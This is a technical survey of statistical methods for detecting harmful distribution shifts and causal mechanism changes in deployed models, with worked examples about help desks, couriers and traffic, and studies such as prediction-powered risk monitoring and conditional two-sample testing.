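A lender that learns of defaults months later cannot use these loss monitors in time. Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues at J.P. Morgan address this case in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024). They train a second model to predict the size of the first model's error from the input alone. The second model's predictions can be poor, as long as it usually ranks large errors above small ones.

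Using labelled data, they choose a cutoff for a "high" true error and another for a high predicted error. The monitor flags every input whose predicted error is above the second cutoff. They search for the pair of cutoffs that catches the most high errors while keeping false flags below 20% of all flags. In deployment, the monitor relies on this inequality:

share of high errors now ≥ share flagged now − share falsely flagged in the old data.

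For instance, suppose 2% of the old inputs were false flags. If the monitor now flags 30% of inputs, at least 28% of all inputs have high errors. After allowing for sampling error, the monitor compares this lower bound with the original share of high errors plus a tolerance. The bound holds only if the share of false flags, averaged over the time since monitoring began, is no higher than it was in the old data.

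Amoukou and colleagues created thousands of shifts in four tabular datasets by training models on data that mostly lacked some kinds of input, then reintroducing those inputs. They used a more sensitive variant of the test, which compares only the high errors that the second model can identify. It caught 83% of the shifts that the same monitor would have caught with true labels, and 11% of its alarms were false. Averaging the predicted errors instead caught 67%, and 41% of those alarms were false.

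In a more realistic test, they used US census data to train an income model for each state in 2014, then applied it to the other states and to later years. The monitor caught 48% of the harmful shifts, and only 1.9% of its alarms were false. The assumption about false flags held in only about half of the cases in these experiments, although it was often violated by less than one percentage point.

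A more basic limitation is that the alarm depends only on the inputs. When a rival music service launches and active subscribers begin to leave, the second model predicts the same errors as before, because the subscribers' listening has not changed. The method can therefore detect harmful input shifts but not a pure change in the label mechanism.

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, replace the second model with the deployed model's uncertainty, which is 1 minus the probability it gives to its top answer. Their assumption is weaker than that of Amoukou and colleagues, because missed high errors can offset additional false flags. It held on photographs with gradually increasing noise, where the stronger assumption failed. However, it failed throughout a test with severe noise and a fixed model. The method is designed for models that keep adjusting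 to new inputs, and it recalibrates its cutoffs as they do. When Schirmer and colleagues made such a model collapse into giving every image the same label, the alarm sounded soon afterwards. The monitor could detect this change in the output mechanism because it uses the model's outputs as well as its inputs. Checking the assumption on live data would still require labels.

A few true labels remove the need for such an assumption. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses another model to label most of the data and a small sample of true labels to correct that model's bias. Suppose the labelling model's estimate of the error rate is 20% on a large unlabelled sample and 19% on a small labelled sample, where the true rate is 14%. The corrected estimate is 20 − (19 − 14) = 15%. This estimate is right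 on average however bad the labelling model is, but a better labelling model makes it more precise.

They tested this on a small language model answering multiple-choice and similar questions, with one true label and 15 unlabelled questions at each step. Harder questions began at step 200, and the average risk passed the limit at step 280. The alarm sounded at about step 500 on average, compared with 530 using the true labels alone. With GPT-4.1 as the labelling model, it sounded at about step 450 on average. These alarms are only modestly earlier, but unlike the label-free methods, this one can detect a harmful change in the label mechanism. The correction also matters for anyone using a language model as a judge, because without it an unannounced update to the judge could change the score even if the monitored model had stayed the same.

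### Harm or mechanism as the target

A shift can be harmful or harmless whether or not the mechanism has changed. A shift counts as harmful here if it raises the average loss by more than the tolerance. The shop's help-desk model can illustrate all four combinations.

| | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| **Input shift** | Before Christmas, more customers ask about opening hours, which the model nearly always gets right. | The shop starts selling abroad, and many customers ask about customs duties, which the model has always handled badly. |
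| **Mechanism shift** | A silent update makes the replies more formal but leaves the facts in them unchanged. | The shop cuts its return period from 60 days to 30, and the model still answers 60. |

A loss alarm should fire for the cases in the right-hand column, and an invariance alarm for those in the bottom row. The results differ for the customs questions, where only the loss alarm should fire, and for the formal replies, where only the invariance alarm should. In both cases the loss alarm seems closer to what the shop wants, since customers are getting wrong answers about customs and the formal tone harms nobody.

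Podkopaev and Ramdas also object to sorting shifts by type because real shifts are often mixed. In medicine, an epidemic changes how common a disease is, while mutations and partly effective vaccines change its symptoms, so neither the input-shift assumption nor the label-shift assumption holds. A loss alarm works for any mixture. It doesn't require choosing which inputs to condition on, or overlap between the old and new data.

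But the right repair depends on the cause, which can't be identified from the loss alone. When its error rate rises, the shop might need to add customs information to the model's instructions, correct the return policy in them, or complain to the supplier about an unannounced update. Someone has to investigate whether a mechanism changed, and which one, before choosing a repair.

An average can also hide a serious change. Suppose 1% of customers ask about returns, and the model has a 10% error rate both on those questions and on all others. An update raises the error rate on returns to 90%. If nothing else changes, the overall error rate rises only to 10.8%, well within a tolerance of 5 points. If the same update also reduces the error rate on all other questions to 9.2%, the overall rate stays at 10%, and a loss alarm will not detect the update however long it runs. A monitor of the output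 mechanism would be slow, because returns questions are rare, but it could accumulate evidence from each one.

The shop could track the loss on returns separately, which is sensible for any topic it already knows is important. But each additional topic needs its own labels and a share of the false-alarm allowance, and the shop has to think of the topic before the update happens. Zhou and colleagues likewise object that metrics fixed in advance can miss a shift nobody expected.

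## Causal change points and invariant sets of inputs

To check whether a mechanism has changed, an operator has to choose which inputs to compare, and the wrong choice can make a stable mechanism appear to change. This can happen when the operator leaves out an input, as in the traffic example, where the operator logged each request's topic but not its difficulty. It can also happen when the operator includes an input that is an effect of the response.

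Suppose 10% of a help-desk model's replies are wrong. Of the customers who get a wrong reply, 40% complain, compared with 2% of the others. In 1,000 requests, this gives 40 complaints about wrong replies and 18 about correct ones, so a reply that draws a complaint has a 69% chance of being wrong. Then the shop enlarges its complaint button, and the two complaint rates rise to 60% and 10%. The same number of requests now gives 60 complaints about wrong replies and 90 about correct ones, so the chance that a reply with a complaint is wrong falls to 40%. A monitor that treats complaints as an input will detect a change in P(Y|X), although the model is as likely as before to get each question wrong.

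Using only the causes of the response as inputs would avoid this false alarm, but operators don't always know which of their logged variables are causes. Huang and colleagues propose trying every set of inputs and reporting a change only if none of them has a stable relation to the response.

### Regression change points and causal change points

The method uses linear regression, which predicts Y by multiplying each input by a coefficient and adding the results to a constant. A residual is the difference between an actual value of Y and its prediction, and the fitted coefficients are the ones that give the smallest average squared residual.

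Economists have tested regressions for changes over time since at least 1960, when Gregory Chow published a test that compares two stretches of data. In 2000, Bruce Hansen published a test that, according to Huang and colleagues, detects changes in the coefficients while allowing the distribution of the inputs to change. This is close to what monitoring for mechanism shifts requires. But such tests take the list of inputs as given, and if the list includes complaints, a bigger button will still change the coefficients.

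A regression change point is a time at which the coefficients on all the inputs, or the distribution of the residuals, change. Huang and colleagues give an example in which X1 and X2 are causes of Y, and X3 is an effect of it:

Y = X1 + X2 + noise

X3 = Y + noise

All the random terms start with a standard deviation of 1. Then X2 and the noise in X3 become twice as variable, while Y's equation stays the same. Later, X1 stops affecting Y and starts to affect X3 directly.

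| Period | Coefficients on X1, X2 and X3 | Coefficients on X1 and X2 only |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 1 |
| After X2 and X3 become noisier | 0.8, 0.8, 0.2 | 1, 1 |
| After X1 stops affecting Y | −0.2, 0.8, 0.2 | 0, 1 |

The full regression changes both times. It includes X3, which is evidence about Y in the same way that a complaint is evidence of a wrong reply. When X3 becomes a noisier indicator of Y, the best prediction puts less weight on it and more on X1 and X2. The regression on X1 and X2 alone changes only when Y's own equation does.

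A subset of the inputs is an invariant set if regressing Y on it gives the same coefficients and residual distribution before and after a given time. A causal change point is a time at which no subset is invariant. In the example, the extra noise does not create a causal change point, because X1 and X2 form an invariant set. When X1 stops affecting Y, the regression changes for all eight subsets. Even for the empty subset, where the regression predicts the average of Y, the residual variance falls from 6 to 5.

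This definition reverses the idea behind invariant causal prediction, which Jonas Peters, Peter Bühlmann and Nicolai Meinshausen proposed in 2016 as a way to find the causes of a response. If the response's mechanism stays the same while other parts of the system change, the regression of the response on its direct causes also stays the same, but many other regressions change. An analyst can therefore test every subset of the inputs, keep the subsets whose regressions look stable, and report only the inputs that all of these subsets share.

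The original method requires the analyst to know which data came from which conditions. Pfister, Bühlmann and Peters (2018), in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Sequential Data*, removed this requirement for data in time order. With tests at the 5% level, there is at least a 95% chance that every input their method reports is a real cause. They assume that nothing changes the response's own mechanism. If something did, they expect the method to reject every subset and report no causes. This failure is harmless in a search for causes, and an analyst monitoring for mechanism shifts can use it as the signal that one has occurred.

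### Testing every subset

To test a stretch of data for a causal change point, Huang and colleagues:

1. split the stretch into two halves;
2. run a Chow test on each subset of the inputs, to check whether the two halves have the same coefficients and residual variance;
3. report a change only if the test rejects for every subset.

The analyst can run each test at the 5% level, without the stricter thresholds usually needed when any one of many tests could give a false alarm. If the mechanism hasn't changed, the set of Y's causes is invariant, and the test on that set has at most a 5% chance of rejecting. A false alarm requires every test to reject, so its probability is also at most 5%, even if the analyst doesn't know which set contains the causes.

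However, the method detects a real change only if the change is visible in every subset, so the least sensitive subset limits the method's power. The Chow test reduces power further because it needs more data than necessary to detect small changes in coefficients. Pfister and colleagues prove this and recommend testing the coefficients and the residual variance separately.

The computation also grows exponentially with the number of inputs, because d inputs have 2^d subsets. Ten inputs have 1,024 subsets, and thirty have more than a billion. The full search is therefore practical for a small table of features, such as a subscriber's listening habits, but not for the thousands of tokens in a language model's prompt.

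Comparing the two halves of a stretch of data can miss a temporary change. If an effect doubles in strength for exactly the middle half of the stretch, both halves contain the same mixture of data with the original and doubled effect, so there is no difference between them for the test to detect.

The empty subset causes a more serious blind spot. Pfister and colleagues describe a stream in which Y = X + noise for 100 observations and Y = −X + noise for the next 100, where X and the noise are both standard normal. The effect of X reverses, but Y has a mean of 0 and a variance of 2 throughout, so the empty subset is invariant and the definition does not count the reversal as a causal change point. The method would also miss an update that changed which posts a content filter blocks but not the share it blocks.

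An operator who is sure that a particular input causes Y can avoid this by testing only the subsets that include that input. The 5% bound still holds, because the set of Y's true causes is among those tested. In the reversed stream, the only remaining subset is X alone, whose coefficient goes from 1 to −1. When Y is a model's own output, the operator knows that the prompt is a cause, so there is no reason to test the empty subset.

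### Finding the date of the change

An operator who wants to question a supplier about an update also needs to know when it happened. Huang and colleagues offer two ways to estimate the date.

One use of the subset test is to prune a list of candidate change points. A standard method first finds the regression change points, which become the candidates. The analyst then applies the subset test to the data between each candidate's two neighbours, and keeps the candidate only if the test rejects for every subset of inputs. If the list contains all the causal change points and two others, testing at the 5% level has at least a 90% chance of removing both others.

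The alternative is to search for the date that minimizes a quantity called the causal stability loss. For each possible date, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Cut the data on each side of the date into short segments.
2. For each subset of inputs, fit a regression to each segment. Compare its mean squared error on that segment with its mean squared error on the rest of the same side.
3. Square these differences and add them up. On each side, keep the total for whichever subset has the smallest one.
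4. Add the totals for the two sides and divide by the number of segments.

If there is one causal change point and the data are split at the correct date, each side has an invariant subset of inputs, so the loss is zero apart from sampling error. Splitting at a wrong date puts data from both mechanisms on the same side, where usually no subset is invariant.

In the earlier example, the regression on all three inputs has a mean squared error of 0.5 in the original period. With the same coefficients, its error rises to 1.25 once X2 and X3 have become noisier. The regression on X1 and X2 is less accurate at first, but it has the lower loss because its error is 1 in both periods.

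When the data contain several causal change points, the point with the lowest loss may not be one of them. So Huang and colleagues also combine the loss with a search that starts with short intervals, which are likely to contain at most one change, and moves on to longer ones.

### Simulations

Huang and colleagues tested these methods on simulated data with four inputs: two causes of Y, one effect of Y, and another variable that influences the effect. They ran every experiment 200 times.

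In the detection experiment, the effects of both causes on Y doubled at some point in the data. The subset test had the most power when the change was in the middle and the least when it was near either end, probably because the test compares the two halves of the data. If the change comes early, the first half mixes old and new data and looks more like the second. This is a serious weakness for monitoring, because operators most want to know about recent changes, and those are always near the end of the data.

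A second experiment placed one causal change point halfway through the data and, at the one-quarter and three-quarter marks, changes that did not affect Y's mechanism. The datasets had 250, 1,000 or 4,000 observations. As the data grew, a standard econometric method set to find a single change increasingly selected the three-quarter mark. With more data, the estimates from the stability loss and from pruning concentrated around the correct halfway mark. But pruning often found no causal change point, even when it started from the true list of regression change points.

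The ranking was different in an experiment with two causal change points and one other change. With 4,000 observations, pruning the standard method's candidates gave the best results. With 1,000, the best method was the short-intervals-first search with the stability loss, followed by pruning. The stability loss also tended to place the change too close to the middle of the data when the true change was near one end.

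Pruning can also keep a wrong date. In a stream of 4,000 observations with a change in the middle, the subset test almost always accepted a candidate up to 800 observations from the true change, because the stretch contained a causal change point, though not at the candidate. Huang and colleagues suggest testing the data on each side of an accepted date separately. If one side has no invariant set, the date is probably wrong or the list is missing a change.

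### A hidden cause

Under some conditions, a causal change point implies that Y's equation has changed, either in its coefficients or in its noise. The relations must be linear, and the noise in Y must be uncorrelated with Y's observed causes. Huang and colleagues show what happens when a hidden variable H affects both X and Y, which breaks the second condition:

X = αH + noise

Y = X + H + noise

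At first α is 1 and all the random terms have a variance of 1. Then the variance of H rises to 2. Later α falls to 0, so H no longer affects X.

| Period | Slope of Y on X | Variance of Y |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3/2 | 6 |
| After H becomes more variable | 5/3 | 10 |
| After H stops affecting X | 1 | 4 |

There are only two subsets here, X and the empty set. Both change each time, so both times are causal change points. The rise in the variance of H changes Y's mechanism as far as an observer can tell, because H is part of the noise in Y. But when H stops affecting X, nothing in Y's equation changes. The true effect of X on Y is always 1. The slope was larger before because X also carried information about H, and it falls when X no longer does.

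For instance, X could be the length of a customer's question, H its unlogged difficulty, and Y the number of errors in the reply. Hard questions tend to be long, so length is a partial proxy for difficulty. If the shop then introduces a form that makes people write as much about easy problems as about hard ones, the relation between length and errors changes, even though the model answers every question as it did before.

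Whether this is a false alarm depends on what the operator wants to know. P(Y|X) has changed, so someone who predicts errors from length needs to refit the prediction. But someone who concluded that the supplier had replaced the model would be wrong. Huang and colleagues defend the definition by arguing that the "observed causal mechanism" changes at such times.

Two more recent papers try to separate these cases. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) classifies drift by its causal origin, with separate categories for changes in a confounder (a variable like H that affects both X and Y) and changes in the target. *Identifying Structural Biases from Causal Mechanism Shifts* (2026) distinguishes intrinsic shifts, which are changes in a variable's full mechanism, from the shifts an analyst observes when some variables are hidden or the data are a selected sample. It assumes that intrinsic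 shifts are rare and independent, so if two variables keep shifting at the same time, it is reasonable to suspect a hidden influence on both.

### A straight line fitted to a curve

Even without hidden variables, an input shift can look like a mechanism shift if the regression has the wrong shape. Suppose Y is exactly X², and X is normally distributed with mean m and variance 1. The slope of the best-fitting line is the covariance of X and X² divided by the variance of X:

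(m³ + 3m) − m(m² + 1) = 2m.

If m moves from 1 to 2, the slope goes from 2 to 4 and the average of Y goes from 2 to 5. Both subsets change, so this counts as a causal change point, although the rule that produces Y is the same and has no noise. The line approximates the curve only where the data are, and the data have moved to a steeper part. Collecting more data doesn't help, because it makes the test more likely to detect the change in slope. Adding X² as a second input would solve the problem, but only an operator who already suspects the shape of the curve would think of it.

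Neural networks can represent curves, but they have the same problem on inputs they haven't learned well. Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026), in *A Continual Validation, Updating, and Decision-Making Framework for Self-Adaptive Digital Twins*, monitor a network that predicts the behaviour of a physical system, such as a metal 3D printer. They track the gradient of the prediction loss, which measures how training on each new observation would change the network's parameters. If the network has learned the true P(Y|X), an input shift leaves the average gradient unchanged. They concede that in practice an input shift may expose errors in the network's fit and so change the gradients, even though P(Y|X) is the same. In the squared example, the line fitted when m is 1 has an average error of 0 when m is 1, but an average error of 1 when m is 2.

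This matters less to Chen and colleagues than it would to someone questioning a supplier. Their alarm triggers retraining, and a network that fits current inputs poorly can benefit from retraining whatever caused the poor fit.

More flexible methods restrict the shape of the relations less but keep other assumptions. *Identifying Causal Mechanism Shifts Under Additive Models with Arbitrary Noise* (Xia, Cui and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for identifying which variables' mechanisms differ between datasets. It allows curved relations and noise of any distribution, but the analyst has to divide the data into datasets beforehand, and the guarantee does not cover a change in the noise alone. *SPACETIME* (Mameche, Cornanguer and colleagues, 2025) searches for the change points and the causal relations together, and chooses the combination that gives the shortest description of the data.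 Both methods assume no hidden confounders.

### From recorded data to live monitoring

Huang and colleagues' method works offline, on a complete record, so it has no average run length or detection delay. Rerunning it after every new observation would bring back the problem of repeated testing. The method is better suited to investigating an alarm raised by another monitor.

Economists had already dealt with repeated testing for ordinary regressions. In 1996, Chia-Shang Chu, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White proposed monitors that compare new data with a stable historical period and control the chance of ever giving a false alarm. The control is approximate, but it improves with a longer historical period. Their monitors still test one regression on a fixed list of inputs.

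Xu and Zhang (2025), in *Quickest Causal Change Point Detection by Adaptive Intervention*, monitor a causal system as the data arrive. At each step, their method can also set one variable to a chosen value, which can make a small change much easier to detect.

Suppose that a variable X affects Y, and that the strength of the effect rises by 0.1. If the analyst holds X at the value c, the average of Y moves by 0.1 × c, so a larger c makes a larger difference. When the noise in Y has a variance of 1, the evidence grows on average by

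½ × 0.1² × (average of X²)

nats per observation. If X varies naturally around 1 with a standard deviation of 1, this is 0.01 nats. If the analyst holds X at 5, it is 0.125. With an average run length of 10,000, whose logarithm is 9.2 nats, the best achievable delay falls from about 920 observations to about 74.

If the analyst sets Y itself, Y no longer depends on X, which hides any change in the link between them. Setting a variable downstream of Y doesn't help. Since the analyst doesn't know which link will change, Xu and Zhang calculate a value for each variable large enough to guarantee that, whichever single link changes, setting the variable at the source of that link gives the most evidence. The method begins with random interventions, then mostly chooses the one for which recent data differ most from the old model. It still chooses at random occasionally to keep its estimates reliable.

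The method has two versions, and both accumulate evidence as CUSUM does. Max-AI keeps a separate score for each variable and raises an alarm when any score passes the threshold. Multi-AI keeps a single score for all the variables and needs a longer window of recent data, because it must also estimate how they vary together. Xu and Zhang prove that, as the average run length grows, the detection delay of both versions approaches the shortest possible with these interventions.

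The proof requires strong assumptions. The causal graph and the old parameters must be known or estimated from plentiful data. All relations must be linear with normally distributed noise, there must be no hidden confounders, and only one parameter may change.

Xu and Zhang simulated systems of 4, 6 and 12 variables, with 1,000 runs per setting. Most of the changes were small, such as an increase of 0.1 in a link whose strength was between 1 and 2. Max-AI detected changes sooner than the same score did with random interventions or with none. Multi-AI was much slower than Max-AI with a short window, but nearly as fast with a long one. When several links changed at once, which violates the assumptions, Multi-AI was the fastest and Max-AI was only slightly slower. The results were similar in two systems based on published studies, one of a marine ecosystem and one of the psychology of mindfulness.

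Input shifts can also trigger an alarm in this monitor. Its null hypothesis is that the whole causal model is unchanged, so a change in an input's average raises that input's score. An operator who cares only about Y could use only Max-AI's score for Y. Before scoring a variable, the method subtracts the part predicted from that variable's causes, so a shift in the inputs does not affect Y's score as long as Y's equation is correct. This amounts to a linear version of betting against a known mechanism.

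Large interventions make that condition harder to meet. If X usually stays near 1 and is then held at 5, the old data give little information about whether the relation is still linear at that value. If it curves, Y's score will rise even though the mechanism has not changed.

Many systems also don't allow the necessary interventions. In the ecosystem example, one change was in the effect of seafloor temperature on calcium carbonate growth, and the best way to detect it would be to set the seafloor temperature. A music service cannot decide how much its subscribers listen. Someone who monitors a hosted model's outputs is in a better position, because they can send the model any prompt.

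## What can be tested when the old mechanism is unknown

An operator who knows the old mechanism can bet against it, but most operators have only a record of old inputs and responses and another of new ones. When the inputs are continuous measurements, no useful test can compare P(Y|X) in the two records while ignoring any difference in P(X) and assuming nothing about the shape of the mechanism.

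### The hardness theorem

Lee, Cha and Kim (2026) prove a limit on tests for a change in P(Y|X) in *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing*. If a test's false-alarm probability is at most α for every pair of continuous distributions with the same P(Y|X), its chance of detecting a real change is also at most α, however large the change and however many observations the analyst has. A 5% test of this kind is therefore no better at detecting a change than an alarm raised at random one time in twenty.

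Suppose a courier's deliveries took 30 minutes on average in March and 40 minutes in April, at every distance. The obvious explanation is a mechanism shift, but a pure input shift could also explain the slowdown. Deliveries may always have averaged 30 minutes when the twelfth decimal digit of the distance was even and 40 minutes when it was odd. If nearly all the March distances had an even digit there and nearly all the April distances had an odd one, the average would rise without any change in P(Y|X).

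This explanation is absurd, but a test that controls false alarms for every pair of distributions has to allow for it. The test may raise an alarm on such data at most 5% of the time. A real slowdown produces data that look the same, so the test will detect a real slowdown at most 5% of the time too. A test that checked the twelfth decimal place could tell the two apart, but for any given test the pattern could be in a later decimal place. Continuous measurements never repeat exactly, so the analyst can't check whether the same distance took longer in April.

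Rajen Shah and Jonas Peters proved the corresponding result for tests of conditional independence in 2020. Invariance, Y ⟂ T | X, is a conditional independence, but their proof treats the date of each observation as random. An analyst comparing two records instead has fixed numbers of old and new observations. Lee and colleagues extend the result to fixed numbers by showing that, if the dates were random, the numbers of old and new observations would rarely be far from the fixed ones. They use the same idea to turn any test of conditional independence into a test for a mechanism shift, though this requires discarding a few observations.

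The theorem also applies to sequential monitors that limit the probability of ever giving a false alarm to α. Checking whether such a monitor has raised an alarm within n observations is itself a test, so for every n, the monitor's chance of detecting a change by then is at most α.

To get a useful test, the analyst has to rule out some explanations in advance. *Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (Chen, Hore and Barber, 2026) lists several ways to do this, such as assuming that the mechanism is smooth or knowing how one of the variables depends on the inputs.

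### Inputs that repeat

The difficulty disappears when inputs take only a few values. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) describes a local permutation test, which shuffles observations only among those with exactly the same input.

For instance, suppose customers ask a help-desk model the same question four times before a suspected update and four times after. The first four answers are right and the last four are wrong. If the mechanism hasn't changed, all 70 ways of dividing the eight answers into four "before" and four "after" are equally likely. Only one of them puts all the wrong answers after the update, so the p-value is 1/70, or about 1.4%. With several different questions, the analyst shuffles the answers within each question and combines the results. The false-alarm guarantee is exact for any sample size and any mechanism, even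 if the mix of questions changes.

However, if every input is different, there is nothing to shuffle, and the test never raises an alarm. Long prompts to a language model rarely repeat word for word, so the test is of little use on ordinary traffic. It is much more useful to an operator who can send the same prompts repeatedly.

### Assuming a smooth mechanism

If inputs don't repeat exactly, the analyst can group similar ones and shuffle within each group. This is approximately valid if the mechanism barely varies within a group. Chen, Hore and Barber study groups chosen after looking at the inputs, including groups of only two. In the courier example, the analyst could pair each March delivery with an April delivery of almost the same distance and count how often the April one was slower. If nothing has changed, the April delivery should be slower in about half the pairs. Chen, Hore and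 Barber prove that when the distributions are smooth, using pairs loses only a limited amount of power compared with an ideal test that uses the true distributions.

If the groups are too coarse, an input shift can cause a false alarm. Suppose April's deliveries cover longer distances overall. The April delivery in each pair will then tend to cover a slightly greater distance, so it will be slower slightly more than half the time. With enough pairs, the test will detect this difference. The extreme case is a single group containing both the easy and the hard requests from the traffic example.

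Massiani, Fiedler and colleagues (2025), in *A Kernel Conditional Two-Sample Test*, use smoothness without forming groups. Their test works as follows:

1. Fit one curve to the old data and another to the new data by kernel ridge regression, which predicts the response at an input from the responses at similar inputs and penalizes rough curves.
2. Put a confidence band around each curve. The bands are narrow where there are many observations and wide where there are few.
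3. Report a change at every input where the two bands do not overlap.

The analyst must supply limits on how rough the true curve can be and on the noise. If both limits are right, the probability that the test ever reports a change at an input where there is none is at most the sum of the two bands' error probabilities. This holds for all inputs and sample sizes at once, so the analyst can repeat the test as data accumulate. The data don't have to be independent, and later inputs may depend on earlier responses.

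The test shows which inputs produced a difference, so a courier could learn that only the long deliveries had slowed down. Comparing inputs locally can also make a change easier to detect. In one simulation, two mechanisms differed only in a small region. When few observations fell in that region, the local test detected the difference more often than a test that combined all the evidence into one number, even though the combined test used the true densities.

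The basic test compares only average responses. The analyst can also detect a change in variance by applying the test to the pair (Y, Y²), or extend it to the whole distribution of the response by choosing a suitable kernel. But testing for more kinds of change makes the test less sensitive to a change in the average alone.

The guaranteed bands are very wide in practice, and nobody knows the right limit on roughness, so Massiani and colleagues set the width by bootstrapping. They draw pairs of data sets from the same record, where any difference must be due to chance, and find how wide the bands must be to avoid most false alarms. The resulting bands are much narrower but have no proven guarantee.

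Another experiment used the test to monitor a simulated physical system, comparing 2,000 reference observations with a sliding window of the latest 50. The test detected a change in the system's dynamics before the window had filled with new data. In systems with more dimensions, the change had to be larger to be detected, possibly because the new dynamics took them into states that the reference data did not cover. The guarantee for repeated testing does not apply here, because it covers a record that keeps growing under one mechanism, while a sliding window creates a new data set at every step, each with its own chance of error.

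If the true mechanism is rougher than the analyst assumed, the bands are too narrow, and an input shift can cause a false alarm by moving the data to a different part of the curve. If the analyst allows for too much roughness, the bands are too wide and the test misses real changes. The data cannot fully determine how much roughness to allow, because the mechanism may be rough between the observed inputs.

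### Resampling the dates

The analyst can instead leave the mechanism unrestricted and learn how the inputs have changed. This is often easier, because inputs are plentiful and studying them doesn't require labels.

The conditional randomization test, which Emmanuel Candès and colleagues introduced in 2018, requires the probability of each date given the input. Suppose the operator in the traffic example has 1,000 requests from each week. The first week had 800 easy and 200 hard requests, and the second had 500 of each. A hard request therefore has a 500/700 = 71% chance of coming from the second week, and an easy one has a 500/1,300 = 38% chance. The operator then:

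1. computes any measure of change from the real data, such as the difference between the two weeks' error rates;
2. keeps every request and its outcome, but draws a new week for it at random, using 71% for hard requests and 38% for easy ones;
3. repeats the second step K times and computes the same measure each time;
4. calculates the p-value as (1 + the number of redrawn data sets with at least as large a measure) / (K + 1).

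The real error rates are 10% and 17.5%. The redrawn data sets have the same rates on average because they reproduce the change in the mix, so the real difference of 7.5 points is typical of them. If the traffic had stayed at 80/20 and the error rate on hard requests had risen to 67.5%, every request would have been equally likely to come from either week. The redrawn data sets would average 13.75% errors in both weeks, and the real difference would be unusually large by comparison.

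If the mechanism hasn't changed, an outcome gives no information about the date beyond what the input already gives, so the real dates are one more random draw. The test is therefore valid with any measure of change, even one based on a badly wrong model of the responses.

*Model-X Change-Point Detection of Conditional Distribution* (Huang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) uses this test to look for a change at an unknown date. For every possible date, its method, MEND, fits one model of the response to the data before that date and another to the data after it, then measures how much the two models' predictions differ. The largest difference is the measure of change. MEND also trains a classifier to estimate the probability of each date given the input, and this classifier can be trained on unlabelled observations too.

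Refitting the models for every redrawn data set is slow. A faster version first learns two candidate mechanisms without using the dates. For each redrawn data set, it then estimates only how closely each period follows one candidate or the other. In one set of simulations, this reduced the average running time from 19 minutes to 30 seconds.

The simulations had ten periods with 100 labelled observations each, plus 1,000 unlabelled observations. In one, the inputs shifted while a curved mechanism stayed the same. At the 5% level, the faster version gave false alarms in 5.4% of runs, compared with 47% to 63% for three older methods. When the mechanism did change, it raised an alarm in 65% of runs. In a test with many inputs and a larger change, it found the exact date of the change in 81% of runs, compared with 8% and 18% for two kernel methods.

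They also applied MEND to 1,000 emergency-department visits to the Duke University Health System between April and December 2022. The response was whether the patient was admitted to hospital, and the inputs included age, vital signs and existing illnesses. MEND detected a change in November (p = 0.016), and the faster version detected one on the same date (p = 0.048). When they generated artificial outcomes for the same patients with no change, MEND gave false alarms in 6.8% of runs and the faster version in 4.5%.

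One suggested explanation for the change is the flu season. The inputs did not include a flu diagnosis, so a rise in flu among patients with the same recorded symptoms would count as a mechanism shift. If flu had been an input, the same rise might have been only an input shift.

Errors in the estimated date probabilities can cause false alarms. If the operator in the traffic example wrongly assumed that every request was equally likely to come from either week, the redrawn data sets would have an average error rate of 13.75% in both weeks. The real difference of 7.5 percentage points would then almost certainly trigger an alarm. Comparing the weeks separately for easy and hard requests would make the test less sensitive to this mistake.

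### Choosing what may change

Three years before MEND, Cobb and Van Looveren (2022) built a more general detector on the same kind of resampling in *Context-Aware Drift Detection*. The operator names a context that may change, as in their animal-photograph example, but here also chooses the quantity whose distribution given that context should stay the same. If the context is the input and the quantity is the correct label, the detector tests for a change in the label mechanism. If the quantity were the model's output instead, the detector would test the output mechanism and would not need labels.

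The detector uses a version of the maximum mean discrepancy to compare recent examples mainly with reference examples from similar contexts. It then trains a classifier to estimate the probability that an example with a given context is recent, and uses these probabilities to redraw the "recent" and "reference" labels. The reference data must cover every context in the recent data, but can also include others. For example, a detector with reference images from both day and night can test a batch taken only at night.

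In an experiment on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the context was the model's own prediction among six broad classes. Recent batches contained images from only some of the predicted classes, a change the detector was supposed to ignore. Its false-alarm rates stayed close to their intended levels, unlike those of a simpler method that selected reference images to match the recent mix of predictions. The detector was also more sensitive than an ordinary test of the whole distribution when the images within one or two classes changed, and about equally sensitive when three or more classes changed.

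As with MEND, a poor classifier can cause false alarms. So can omitting from the context something that normally varies, as omitting difficulty did in the traffic example. If the context includes something that changes only because of a fault, the detector may attribute the fault's effects to an allowed change in context.

### Estimating the density ratio

With two periods, the probability of each date given the input carries the same information as the density ratio. When the two periods have equally many observations, the density ratio is the odds that an input comes from the new period. In the traffic example it is 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for hard requests and 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for easy ones. Weighting the first week's requests by these numbers gives an error rate of

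0.8 × 0.625 × 5% + 0.2 × 2.5 × 30% = 17.5%,

which matches the second week. In general, as Lee and colleagues show, the mechanism is unchanged exactly when the old joint distribution, weighted by the density ratio, equals the new one. The analyst can then use an ordinary test for comparing two distributions, modified to use the weights.

*A Distribution-Free Test of Covariate Shift Using Conformal Prediction* (Hu and Lei, 2020) tests whether the mechanism has changed without needing to know the old one. Hu and Lei take one new example and a batch of old ones, and score each by how much more typical its response is of the old mechanism than of the new one. They then calculate the share of scores below the new example's, weighting each by its density ratio. If the mechanism hasn't changed, this share is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If it has changed, new examples tend to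 have low scores, so the share averages less than one half. They repeat this for many new examples, each with its own batch of old ones, and raise an alarm if the average share is too low.

Both the scores and the density ratio come from classifiers trained to distinguish old data from new. A bad score only makes real changes harder to detect, but a bad density ratio causes false alarms. Hu and Lei showed this in simulations of the test at the 5% level. When they estimated the ratio with logistic regression, which suited the simulated data, the false-alarm rate was between 4% and 7%. With a random forest, which combines many decision trees, it ranged from 10% with 200 new examples to 100% with 5,000 new examples and large batches. When they kept the random forest's scores but used the true density ratio, the rate returned to about 5%.

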